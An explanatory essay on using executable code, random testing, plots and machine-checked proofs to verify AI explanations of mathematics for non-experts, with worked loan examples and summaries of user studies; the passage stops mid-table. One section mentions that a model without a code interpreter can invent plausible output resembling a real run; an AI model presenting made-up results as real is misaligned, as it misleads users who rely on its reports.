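# Executable code as a check on AI explanations of mathematics the user cannot verify

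## The user's problem and the kinds of executable check

An executable check is a piece of code whose output helps show whether an explanation is right. AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude can both explain mathematics and write code, so a user who cannot judge an explanation can ask for a check such as a worked example, a numerical test, a plot, or a proof that a second program verifies line by line. Running the code may expose a mistake the user would miss by reading. Evidence on whether it does comes from experiments on people, tests of models, and the experience of mathematicians and teachers.

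A non-expert here is someone who cannot judge the explanation by reading it. Many programmers fit this definition, as do many people who cannot read code.

### A wrong explanation that reads well

Suppose someone borrows 12,000 dollars for a year at 6% interest, charged at 0.5% a month, and asks a model to explain the monthly payment. The model answers that the debt grows by 0.5% a month to 12,000 × 1.005¹² = 12,740.13 dollars after twelve months, so the borrower should pay a twelfth of that, 1,061.68 dollars, each month. The explanation is clear and its arithmetic is correct, but the payment should be 1,032.80 dollars, because the borrower repays part of the debt every month and owes interest only on what is left.

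A leading model of late 2026 would be very unlikely to get something this standard wrong. The example is simplified, but real cases pose the same problem. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams and separated mistakes students would spot from mistakes they would hardly ever spot. In a question about owners of dogs and cats, the model brought in birds and fishes, which any student would notice. In eight other pieces of feedback, it confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order (small, medium, large), with nominal ones, whose categories have none. A student still learning the distinction would have no basis for questioning that feedback.

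Professionals have defences here that non-experts lack. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes a "smell" that human arguments have, which experienced mathematicians use to judge how convincing a proof is well before they check the steps. They can also check the steps themselves. Bryce Kerr, a number theorist, told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, that he generally asks an AI to explain the big picture of an AI paper and then tries to fill in the details himself, rather than reading the paper directly. A non-expert can ask for the same explanation but can't fill in the details.

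Some people submit AI-generated proofs without checking them. On Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt said he had counted about twelve papers on the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem with a million-dollar prize, that appeared on the main preprint server in September 2025. As far as he could tell, eleven were AI-generated nonsense. The online database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, and according to *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), several of the submitters have said they are unqualified to verify them.

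### What can be wrong

Each part of an explanation can be wrong separately. In the loan example, the *definition* that matters is that of the interest rate, because "6% a year" can mean 0.5% a month or growth of exactly 6% over the year, which is about 0.487% a month. The *claim* is the general rule for the payment. The *steps* are the reasons for the rule, and one of them (that the debt grows for twelve months with no payments) is false. The *final answer* is 1,061.68.

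Error counts suggest that models go wrong mostly in their reasoning steps and their reading of the question. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 230 errors in logic and reasoning, 185 in understanding the problem and only 32 in knowledge of mathematical concepts. The misunderstandings include 53 cases where the model ignored a condition in the problem and 31 where it added one. Code may not catch a misread question, because the same model may write the same misreading into the code.

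A right answer can also rest on a wrong argument. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* to illustrate one of six kinds of unsound solution they found behind correct answers from a small model. In the most common kind, with 34 cases, the model used an operation without checking that its conditions held, such as dividing by x without checking whether x is zero. In 21 cases, the correct expression simply appeared after some confused steps. Mang and colleagues think memorised answers are a likely contributor.

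They then gave larger models 32 questions on which the small model had reached the right answer only by bad arguments. GPT-5 produced an unsound solution with a correct answer in 4 of 29 cases, and o4-mini in 12 of 25. The questions were deliberately chosen to be difficult, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, and the models date from 2025. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work that found a gap of around 16 percentage points between correct answers and correct reasoning, but finds that the gap is smaller for the best and largest models. An unsound argument behind a correct number may do no harm to a user who wants only the loan payment, but it matters to one who plans to use the argument again.

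### The kinds of check

The simplest check is a *worked instance*, which runs one case from beginning to end so the user can see what happens. For the loan, that means charging interest and subtracting a payment twelve times.

```python
balance = 12000
for month in range(12):
    balance = balance * 1.005 - 1061.68
print(balance)
```

The user sees one number, about −356.29. A correct payment would bring the debt to zero, so this one is too high. With a payment of 1,032.80, the code prints about −0.04, which is due to rounding. The user can follow this without knowing the formula for loan payments, but does need some understanding of what a loan is. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) reviews research in which expert readers of proofs also test assertions with examples, while novices tend to reason in the abstract without them.

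A *numerical check* evaluates a claim at particular values and compares the results. For example, a program could use the model's formula to compute the payments on a thousand random loans, run each loan to its end and print the largest leftover balance. The user then only has to see whether that number is close to zero. Agreement at many values supports a general claim but may not settle it. Number theorists had numerical reasons to doubt that Landau-Siegel zeros (hypothetical exceptions to the expected pattern of the prime numbers) exist, but, as Quanta Magazine recounts, nobody could rule them out until an AI proof appeared in October 2026.

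*Exhaustive search over small cases* tests every case up to some size. For the crossing-out trick, a short loop can test all 729 fractions like 16/64, where the digits run from 1 to 9 and the last digit on top equals the first digit below. Crossing out gives the right value for only 13 of them, and nine of those are trivial, such as 22/22. The user sees a list of the 716 failures, starting with 11/12.

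*Computer algebra* software manipulates symbols exactly, without putting in particular numbers. The user or the model enters the general expression for the balance after the last payment, substitutes the proposed formula for the payment, and has the software simplify the result. If the formula is right, the answer should be 0, but the software sometimes misses a simplification and returns a complicated expression that does equal zero. A non-expert cannot tell this from the nonzero expression that a wrong formula leaves.

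A *plot* of the loan balance by month should show a line that reaches zero at month twelve. With the wrong payment, the line ends 356 dollars below zero. But on a scale of 12,000 dollars, that gap is only about 3% of the plot's height, and a user who glances at it may well think the line ends at zero.

A *machine-checked proof* is the most demanding kind of check. Someone writes a theorem and its proof as code in a proof assistant such as Lean, and the software checks every inference. For the loan, the theorem would state that the formula leaves a balance of zero for every loan, every positive interest rate and every number of months. The user sees either no error or an error that marks where the proof lacks a justification. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) presents results for a far bigger proof in a table, which reports that all 175,187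 files compile with zero errors and that separately written checking programs accept the proof. A layperson can see from the table that the proof passed these checks, but not why the theorem is true.

### Four links

Any of these checks can help only if the code tests the right claim, actually runs, and produces different output when the explanation is wrong. The user also has to notice the difference and interpret it correctly.

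The code has to check the right claim. The loan code assumes 0.5% a month. If the contract defines the rate differently, the code can confirm a payment that the lender will never ask for. The same problem arises in research mathematics. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the Lean proof covers a single counterexample, while the papers state more, including that there are infinitely many. A reader who hears that Lean checked "the result" could easily assume that it checked all of these claims. Audits of formal statements, analyses of shared errors and case reports on proof assistants are all relevant to whether code checks the right claim.

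Some chatbots have a code interpreter, which lets the model run code and read the output while it answers. A model without one can still write code and then make up plausible output that looks much like the result of a real run. Evidence about real runs includes benchmark experiments that give models a working interpreter and reports of people who reran a proof on their own machines.

*A telling output.* Suppose the model offers this as its check on the loan:

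```python
print(12000 * 1.005**12 / 12)
```

The code runs and prints 1061.68 after rounding, the figure given in the explanation, but it has only repeated the mistaken calculation. Computing 16/64 and getting 0.25 is no better as a test of the crossing-out method. Both the logic of testing and benchmark experiments that count how many wrong answers pass a check bear on this link.

The user also has to read the output correctly. The borrower must take −356.29 as a sign of trouble and −0.04 as harmless, but some users will misjudge both numbers or never look at them. Long prose explanations make this harder. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual step-by-step answer as a "wall of text" in which finding one subtle mistake means parsing several sentences and rebuilding the argument in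 one's head. Experiments on people and classroom studies provide evidence on how well users read such output.

No published experiment appears to test all four links together with non-experts and a current model, so the evidence has to come from separate studies. A good result on one link means little if another link fails.

### How good the models are now

Most of the experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, and AI mathematics has changed enormously since. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models because they could not reliably multiply. In mid-2025 models won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and on November 20, 2026 the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the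 proof working with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that he released it as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper in English. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AIs 68 open Erdős problems, chosen for interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved only 3%, and the other four solved none. AIs' written proofs have also not become trustworthy as quickly as their results have improved. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) reports that AI-written proofs commonly contain subtle, sometimes fatal mistakes, and that they often explain routine steps at excessive length while glossing over the new parts.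 In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted three withdrawn proofs within days of OpenAI's release of hundreds of AI papers in October 2026.

So an error rate measured on a 2023 model is not a reliable estimate for today's models. Findings about people may stay accurate longer, since users have not changed as fast as models have. They could still mislead, because participants who catch arithmetic slips may do much worse on the subtler errors that remain. None of the successes above measures how often a current model gives a non-expert a wrong explanation, which is the rate we really want to know.

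### Counting what a check lets through

Two quantities describe how well a check performs. The *accepted-error rate* is the fraction of wrong items among those the check lets through. A *false alarm* is a correct item that the check flags as wrong. Take 100 explanations, 20 of them wrong, with invented counts:

| | Check passes it | Check flags it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
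| Explanation is wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

The check passes 81 explanations, 5 of which are wrong, so the accepted-error rate is 5/81, or about 6%. Without the check, a user who believed every explanation would have had an accepted-error rate of 20%. The check also wrongly rejects 4 of the 80 correct explanations.

Both figures depend on how often the model errs. Suppose a much better model gives 20 wrong explanations in 1,000, and the same check still catches three quarters of the errors and flags 5% of the correct explanations. The accepted-error rate drops to about 0.5%, but 49 of the 64 flagged explanations are correct. A user who looks into the first few flags and finds nothing wrong has a good reason to stop looking, even though 15 of the remaining flagged explanations are wrong.

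## What running a check can show in principle

How many wrong explanations a check misses depends partly on the kind of claim it tests. A program can test only a finite number of cases, while most mathematical claims cover infinitely many. Even a million passing cases may therefore prove nothing, although a single case is sometimes enough to settle the question.

### The form of the claim

"A payment of 1,061.68 dollars clears this loan in twelve months" is a claim about one case, and running the short loan program shows whether it is true, apart from rounding.

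A *universal* claim covers every object of some kind, and one counterexample refutes it. The crossing-out rule for fractions is universal, so its failure on 11/12 proves it false.

With an *existence* claim, one example is enough for a proof. For decades nobody knew whether the cubes of three whole numbers, some of them possibly negative, could add up to 42. In 2019 the mathematicians Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found three that do, and one line of Python confirms it:

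```python
print((-80538738812075974)**3 + 80435758145817515**3 + 12602123297335631**3)
```

The output is 42. A user can accept this without knowing how Booker and Sutherland found the numbers. Earlier searches had found no solution, but that showed only that none existed in the range they covered.

Some claims are of a kind that no finite run can prove or refute. A program that lists a million prime numbers does not prove that there are infinitely many, and no list of primes would count against the claim. Euclid's proof establishes it in a few lines.

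| Claim | Every tested case agrees | A tested case disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| About one case | Proved, apart from rounding | Refuted |
| About every member of a finite set | Proved, if the code tested all of them | Refuted |
| About every member of an infinite set | Not proved | Refuted |
| That something exists | Proved by one example | Still open: another case may work |

The wording of an explanation can make it unclear whether a claim is about one case or every case. "You should pay a twelfth of the final debt each month" sounds like a statement about one loan, but the reasoning behind it is a rule for all loans. Checking the rule for every loan is harder than checking it for this one.

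### Patterns that hold for a while

The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, starting with 41, 43, 47 and 53. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41². A user who asked for the first forty cases would see only primes.

A mathematician would probably try n = 41 early on, because 41 obviously divides 41² + 41 + 41. A non-expert has no reason to pick 41, but can get much of the benefit by testing random numbers from a wider range. Fourteen of the values of n from 0 to 99 give a number that is not prime. Twenty random draws from that range will include at least one of them about 95% of the time, while testing the first twenty values in order will find none.

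Majumdar and Trizac (2019), in *When random walkers help solving intriguing integrals*, give an example of a pattern that fails even sooner. Straight lines join every pair of points on a circle and divide the inside into regions, with no three lines crossing at the same place inside the circle. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give 31 instead of 32.

David and Jonathan Borwein described the Borwein integrals in 2001. An integral measures the area under a curve. The area under sin(t)/t from zero to infinity is π/2. Multiplying the function by sin(t/3)/(t/3) leaves the area at exactly π/2, and so does multiplying it again by the same expression with 5 in place of 3, then 7, 9, 11 and 13, so the first seven integrals are equal. Including the factor with 15 lowers the area to about 0.499999999992646π (Schmid, 2014, *Two curious integrals and a graphic proof*),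 which is about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ less than π/2.

A typical numerical check would miss this. Code that compares decimal numbers has to allow for rounding, so it treats two numbers as equal if they are close enough. Python's standard function for this allows a relative difference of up to one part in a billion by default.

```python
from math import isclose, pi
print(isclose(0.499999999992646 * pi, pi / 2))
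```

This prints `True`, although the two numbers are different. A stricter limit would catch the difference but would also reject many correct results because of harmless rounding. For example, with a limit of one cent, the loan check would reject the correct payment, which leaves a balance of −0.04 dollars. Exact arithmetic avoids this problem. *Integration by differentiation* (Jia, Tang and Kempf, 2016) gives the shortfall of the eighth integral as an exact fraction of π that is plainly not zero.

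People can misinterpret even a correct output. Schmid recounts that a researcher who checked these integrals with a computer algebra package saw the pattern break and concluded that the software had a bug.

Majumdar and Trizac explain the break by imagining a crowd of walkers on a line, all starting at 0. Each walker's first step is a random distance of up to 1 to the left or right, which spreads the crowd evenly between −1 and 1. The next steps are at most 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on. The integral equals π times the density of the crowd at 0, which is 1/2 after the first step. Later steps blur the edges of the crowd, but the density at 0 stays the same until walkers from the edge can get back to the middle. The steps from 1/3 to 1/13 add up to about 0.955, which is too short to get back. Adding 1/15 brings the total to about 1.022, so a very few walkers reach the middle and the density there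 changes.

Schmid shows that with an extra factor of 2cos(t), the pattern lasts until the factor with 113. It can last far longer. *A Pattern That Eventually Fails* (2018) presents an identity of the same family that Greg Egan proved must eventually break down. If the later steps are 1/101, 1/201, 1/301 and so on, their sum exceeds 1 only after about 10⁴³ steps, so no computer could find the first failure by checking the cases in order.

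Mathematicians like these examples because they are surprising. Many everyday false claims fail much sooner. The false rule (a + b)² = a² + b² fails unless a or b is zero, and the wrong loan payment fails for every loan that carries interest. A few test cases would expose either one. But a user who sees twenty passes can't tell whether the claim is true or, like the surprising examples, fails only in a case not yet tested.

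### Where random testing comes with a guarantee

A few random tests are almost as good as a proof for one large class of claims, those stating that two polynomials are equal for all values of their variables. Many formulas in school algebra are claims of this kind. A polynomial is an expression built from variables and numbers by adding, subtracting and multiplying, such as x³ − 2xy + 5. Its degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any one term, counting repeats, which is 3 in this example. Two polynomials are equal for all values if their difference is always zero.

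A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable is zero at no more than d points. So if two polynomials of degree 10 agree at 11 different points, they are the same polynomial, and the finite check is a complete proof. *Characterizing Arithmetic Read-Once Formulae* (2014) states the version for several variables, where the test points form a grid with more values for each variable than the polynomial's degree in that variable. Lipton (2009), in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, notes that without randomness a test may need as many as (d + 1)ⁿ points for n variables. For degree 10 and ten variables, that is about 26 billion points.

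Random points reduce this to one or two. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma concerns a nonzero polynomial of degree d whose variables each get a random value from a finite set S. The probability that the polynomial comes out as zero is at most

d / |S|,

where |S| is the number of values in the set. The number of variables makes no difference. For d = 10 and a million possible values, a wrong identity passes one test with probability at most 10/1,000,000, or one in 100,000. It passes two independent tests with probability at most one in ten billion.

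The proof is short for two variables, x and y. We group the polynomial by powers of x and call the highest power that appears i. Its coefficient is a polynomial in y of degree at most d − i, so a random y makes it zero with probability at most (d − i)/|S|. If the coefficient is not zero, the remaining polynomial in x has degree i, and a random x makes it zero with probability at most i/|S|. These two bounds add up to d/|S|. The same argument extends to more variables, one at a time.

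The lemma has roots in software testing. Lipton recalls that the version he and Richard DeMillo published in 1978 was meant for software engineers, and that they left out a formal statement because they thought it would put those readers off. The lemma is now a standard research tool. *Simple generators of rational function fields* (2026) uses it for many of its results about probabilities, and Kim and Tan's *The Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* (2023) presents a version as a machine-checked theorem.

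The wrong loan rule shows how this works for a user. For a twelve-month loan, the final balance is a polynomial in the amount borrowed and the monthly growth factor (1.005 in the original example). The code below multiplies everything by 12 to keep all the numbers whole.

```python
import random
for trial in range(2):
    loan = random.randrange(10**6)
    growth = random.randrange(10**6)
    debt = 12 * loan
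    for month in range(12):
        debt = debt * growth - loan * growth**12
    print(debt)
```

If the rule were right, the code would print 0 twice, but it almost certainly prints two enormous negative numbers. The polynomial has degree 24, so the chance that the code prints 0 both times despite the mistake is below one in a billion. No real loan balance grows 500,000-fold every month, but unrealistic values test a polynomial identity as well as realistic ones do.

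The guarantee depends on a few conditions that a non-expert could easily overlook. One is that the test values must be random, so the code needs to call a random number generator instead of using values the model chose. The polynomial (x − 1)(x − 2)⋯(x − 10) is zero at every whole number from 1 to 10 and nowhere else, so testing it only at 1, 2 and 3 would wrongly suggest that it is always zero.

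The arithmetic also has to be exact. Decimal rounding can make a true identity look slightly false, and some programs store whole numbers in a fixed space and wrap around to zero when the numbers get too big. Bünz and Fisch (2022), in *Schwartz-Zippel for multilinear polynomials mod N*, show that this wrap-around can badly break the bound. In 64-bit arithmetic, x⁶⁴ is zero for every even x, so the chance of a zero is one half. A naive use of the lemma would put it at 64/2⁶⁴, which is practically nothing. Python's ordinary whole numbers don't wrap around, but those in some of its numerical libraries do.

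Finally, the claim has to be about polynomials. Cook (2026), in *Spot checking polynomial identities*, notes that programmers can recast a wide range of computations as claims about polynomials, and that one evaluation may be convincing enough with the huge sets of numbers common in cryptography. The loan formula fits only when the number of months is fixed, because that number is an exponent, so the lemma covers one loan length at a time. Claims about primes, inequalities and infinite sums need a good deal of extra work to fit, if they can fit at all.

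### What random tests show about other claims

Even when the lemma doesn't apply to a claim, passing random tests limits how common counterexamples are likely to be. If a fraction p of all cases are counterexamples, n random tests all miss them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So if all n tests pass, we can be 95% confident that the fraction of counterexamples is below about 3/n.

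This is the "rule of three", which comes up often in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. After 300 operations without one, the risk could still be as high as 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule to drug trials and warns that a side effect nobody observed in a trial may still exist.

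For mathematics the warning matters even more, since one counterexample is enough to make a universal claim false. Take the claim that (x − 1)² is at least 0.000001 for every number x. It fails at x = 1, but only for values within 0.001 of 1. If a program picks x at random between 0 and 10, each test has a 0.02% chance of landing there, so 300 tests will all pass about 94% of the time. The rule of three would then correctly put the failing share below 1%, even though the claim is false.

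By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a false polynomial identity fails at almost every point of a large enough set, so testing a few random points will almost certainly expose it. A false inequality or a false claim about primes may have only one counterexample in the range, which random tests can easily miss.

The rule of three also applies only to the cases the program draws from. The usual formula for a loan payment divides by a quantity that is zero when the interest rate is zero. A program that draws random rates between 0% and 20% will almost never draw exactly 0%, but shops often offer interest-free credit, and there the formula gives an error instead of a payment. A user who asks for random cases should also ask for special ones: zero, one, negative numbers, equal values, and the largest and smallest inputs that make sense.

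### False alarms and misleading pictures

Besides letting a wrong claim pass, a check can reject a correct one, because computers usually round decimal numbers to about 16 significant digits.

Suppose a model correctly explains that (1 − cos x)/x² gets closer and closer to 1/2 as x shrinks towards zero. A careful user asks for the value at a very small x, and then at smaller ones. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers handle decimals, the results are:

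| x | Computed value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.50004 | 0.50000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.49960 | 0.50000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0.50000 |

The true cosine of 10⁻⁸ is about 1 − 0.00000000000000005. The closest number the computer can store is 1, so the subtraction gives 0, and dividing 0 by x² also gives 0. Following the explanation, the user tried smaller and smaller values, which caused this error. If the model had wrongly explained that the expression approaches 0, the last row would have seemed to confirm it.

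An expert would rewrite 1 − cos x as 2 sin²(x/2), which avoids subtracting nearly equal numbers and gives 0.5 at all three values. A non-expert could ask the model to repeat the calculation with 50 digits. A result that changes a lot at higher precision is evidence about the arithmetic and only weak evidence about the claim.

Plots can mislead even without rounding. The harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, grows without limit, because the terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on without end. But a plot of the first 10,000 running totals climbs steeply to about 5.2 within the first 100 terms and then flattens. The last 5,000 terms add only about 0.7. Most people would say the curve was settling near 10.

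Extending the plot of the harmonic series hardly helps, since the total passes 20 only after about 272 million terms and 100 only after about 1.5 × 10⁴³. (The Borwein pattern with steps of 1/101, 1/201 and so on lasts so long because those steps add up about a hundredth as fast as the harmonic series.) In the common low-precision 32-bit format, a total computed by adding the terms in order stops growing at about 15.4, after two million terms, because each new term is too small to change the stored number. A user who ran this code would have apparently solid numerical evidence for the false claim that the series converges.

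In a better plot, each step along the horizontal axis would multiply the number of terms by ten, and the totals would lie close to a straight line that keeps rising. But the non-expert was using the plot to learn how the series behaves, and would already need some idea of that to choose this axis.

### How much a passed check should raise confidence

Since a pass rarely proves anything outright, the practical question is how much it should change a user's mind. Bayes' rule gives the answer from three quantities: the share r of explanations that are right before any check, the share a of right explanations that pass, and the share b of wrong ones that pass. After a pass, the probability that the explanation is right is

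r × a / (r × a + (1 − r) × b).

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of explanations are right, and that 98% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones pass the check. Then 0.80 × 0.98 = 78.4% of all explanations are right and pass, while 0.20 × 0.10 = 2% are wrong and pass. A pass therefore raises confidence that an explanation is right from 80% to 0.784/0.804, or about 97.5%.

Now suppose the same model writes both the explanation and the code, and often makes the same mistake in both, so that 73% of wrong explanations pass. Wrong explanations that pass now make up 0.20 × 0.73 = 0.146 of the total, and confidence after a pass is 0.784/0.930, or about 84%. Running the code has raised the user's confidence by only four percentage points, from 80%. The accepted-error rate is about 16%, compared with 2.5% for the better check.

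| | 10% of wrong ones pass | 73% of wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence before the check | 80% | 80% |
| Confidence after a pass | 97.5% | 84% |
| Probability of a mistake after a failure | 92% | 77% |

The last row shows that a failed check is strong evidence of a mistake even when most wrong explanations pass, because right explanations fail only 2% of the time in this example. A check that shares many of the model's errors can therefore still be worth running, as long as the user takes failures seriously and treats a pass as weak evidence. Rounding problems also weaken the evidence from a failure, because they cause some right explanations to fail.

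As models improve, a pass from a poor check adds even less confidence. If 98% of explanations are right and 73% of wrong ones pass, a pass raises confidence from 98% to about 98.5%.

Running more checks helps only if they can fail for different reasons. In the example where 80% of explanations are right, two independent checks that each pass 10% of wrong explanations would together pass 1%, and confidence after both would be about 99.7%. But if the second check contains the same misreading of the question as the first, passing it adds no evidence. Adding more test points to a single check doesn't fix a misreading either. For a polynomial identity, two random points already reduce the chance of a false identity passing by luck to around one in ten billion. But if the code tests the wrong identity in 5% of the cases where the explanation is wrong, and that wrong identity happens to be true,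 at least 5% of wrong explanations will pass however many points are tried. In the same example, that would cap the user's confidence at about 98.7%.

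## Experiments on people checking mathematics laid out as code

A user can miss a mistake even when a check exposes it. Zhou and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing this. They showed students solutions to school mathematics problems, most of them wrong, and recorded how many mistakes the students caught. Students who saw the solutions laid out like a computer program did better than students who read ordinary prose. But none of the code independently tested the solutions, and students who read a tidier version of the prose did nearly as well.

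### What the students saw

Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates at two US universities. They dropped four who averaged under 20 or over 400 seconds a question, which left 125. All had taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school. With no time limit, each student read ten explanations of problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and said whether each explanation was right and, if not, which step was wrong.

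Nine of the ten explanations contained a planted mistake, one from each of the nine types listed in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024). One of the problems is to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The right answer is 50. The invented examples below show what each type of mistake could look like in this problem.

| Type of mistake | Example |
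|---|---|
| Calculation | 10 × 6 = 50 |
| Counting | Counts the tiles along the width one by one and gets 9 |
| Wrong value from the problem | Uses 8-inch tiles |
| Contradictory step | Finds a width of 5 feet, then uses 6 feet |
| Missing step | Multiplies 60 by 120 and calls the result square feet |
| Invented fact | Subtracts 15 square feet for a bathtub |
| Unit conversion | Divides 7,200 square inches by 12 to get square feet |
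| Wrong operator | Adds 5 and 10 instead of multiplying |
| Wrong formula | Computes the perimeter |

The researchers randomly assigned each student one format for all ten explanations. *Plain prose* was the usual step-by-step text. *Stepped prose* showed one step at a time, with buttons to go forward and back. The problem and a short summary of its numbers stayed on screen beside the steps, and each quantity had its own colour throughout. The *graph* format had the same side panel, buttons and colours, but drew the quantities as boxes joined by arrows.

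The last format used *pseudo-code*, which looks like a program but is meant for people to read. Each step of the explanation became one line, and a panel listed the current value of every variable. The bathroom problem might look like this, with the unit-conversion mistake from the table:

```
tile   = 6                 # inches
width  = 10 * tile         # 60 inches
length = 20 * tile         # 120 inches
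area   = width * length    # 7,200 square inches
answer = area / 12         # 600 square feet
```

The student presses a button to step through the program. The panel adds a width of 60 at the second line, a length of 120 at the third, and an area of 7,200 at the fourth. The last line gives the answer as 600. A student who remembers that a square foot is 12 × 12 = 144 square inches will see that the last line divides by the wrong number. One who doesn't may still wonder about a 600-square-foot bathroom, since that is bigger than many flats.

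### The results

| Format | Judged right or wrong correctly | Found the faulty step | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Stepped prose | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat plain prose by a statistically significant margin on both measures of accuracy, though the differences for stepped prose were barely significant (p = 0.047 and 0.045). The three interactive formats did not differ significantly from one another, and no two formats differed significantly in time.

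The formats also didn't differ significantly on any single type of mistake. This is weak evidence that the type doesn't matter, because each student saw only one mistake of each type and, with around 31 students per format, the experiment could have detected only very large differences.

Zhou and colleagues also report the same overall test statistic, H = 13.12, for judging, finding the faulty step and time, which is apparently an error. H measures how far apart the four groups are, and three different outcomes would almost never produce the same value to two decimal places. The figure for time looks the most doubtful, since the group averages differ by less than 7 seconds while individual times vary by around 40. The main findings don't depend on the repeated number, because the comparisons between plain prose and each interactive format have their own statistics for the two accuracy measures.

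A more serious problem is that "incorrect" was the right answer to nine of the ten questions. A student who gave that answer every time without reading anything would have scored 90%, better than the average in every group, so a format that merely made students more suspicious would have raised their scores. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say that a balanced test would have needed 18 questions and tired the students.

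The scores still limit how many of the wrong explanations readers could have accepted. Readers of plain prose misjudged 2.65 of the ten explanations on average. At most one of those was the correct explanation, so they accepted between 1.65 and 2.65 of the nine wrong ones, or 18% to 29%. The same calculation for pseudo-code gives 8% to 19%. But each student saw only one correct explanation, so the experiment provides very little evidence about how often students reject correct explanations. Those false alarms matter more in ordinary use, where most explanations from a current model are right.

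Finding the faulty step is a sounder measure, because merely suspecting an error doesn't help a student much in locating it. The explanations had four to seven steps, so a student who guessed would pick the right one 14% to 25% of the time. The rise from 66.1% to 80.1% suggests that students reading pseudo-code understood more of what had gone wrong.

### Whether the code made the difference

Pseudo-code raised the share of faulty steps that students found by 14 percentage points, and stepped prose, which contained no code, raised it by 13.2. Students probably benefited from features that the two formats shared and plain prose lacked, such as the summary, the colours and the problem staying in view. The experiment did not test these features separately.

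A better code display might have done more. The pseudo-code format was the only interactive one that did not reveal the explanation one step at a time. When the researchers asked whether showing one step at a time made the explanation clearer, only 57% of the pseudo-code group gave a neutral or positive rating, compared with 82% for stepped prose and 97% for the graph. The pseudo-code group may have been rating a feature that their format mostly lacked. The same group gave the highest ratings for engagement, although Zhou and colleagues suspect that the notation took extra effort for students unused to code. They do not report how many of the students could program.

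The bigger limitation is that the pseudo-code restated the explanation's reasoning, including its mistakes. If the planted mistake was 10 × 6 = 50, the panel presumably had to show 50 to preserve it. A real code interpreter would have computed 60. Real code would also avoid many contradictory steps, because a program that stores the width as 5 uses 5 from then on. The other seven types of mistake would mostly remain, since Python will divide 7,200 by either 12 or 144, whichever the code specifies.

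*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) draws a similar distinction in an experiment where people solve school-level problems with AI "peers". One peer, Alice, makes arithmetic errors, while another, Charlie, calculates accurately but applies formulas wrongly. Running code would help a lot with Alice's mistakes but very little with Charlie's.

A check can catch the bathroom mistake only if it reaches the answer by another route. Each tile is half a foot on each side and covers a quarter of a square foot, so 200 tiles cover 50 square feet. A user who saw 50 from this check next to 600 in the explanation would know that something was wrong without finding the faulty line. Zhou and colleagues did not give anyone this kind of check, so their results can't show how much it helps.

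Their students also weren't non-experts in the sense used here, because undergraduates can solve grade-school problems and could work out the answer themselves if they doubted an explanation. Zhou and colleagues defend the choice by comparing the students to programmers who review a colleague's code. The comparison is reasonable for people who supervise AI work they understand, but it doesn't cover the borrower who doesn't know how loan payments work.

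### People who cannot solve the problem

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates, who were much closer to that borrower. The problems covered mathematics, physics and chemistry and came from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

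There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer, and the others also saw one of four kinds of text:

| What participants saw | Correct judgments | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| The model's full reasoning | 60.4% | 41.9% |
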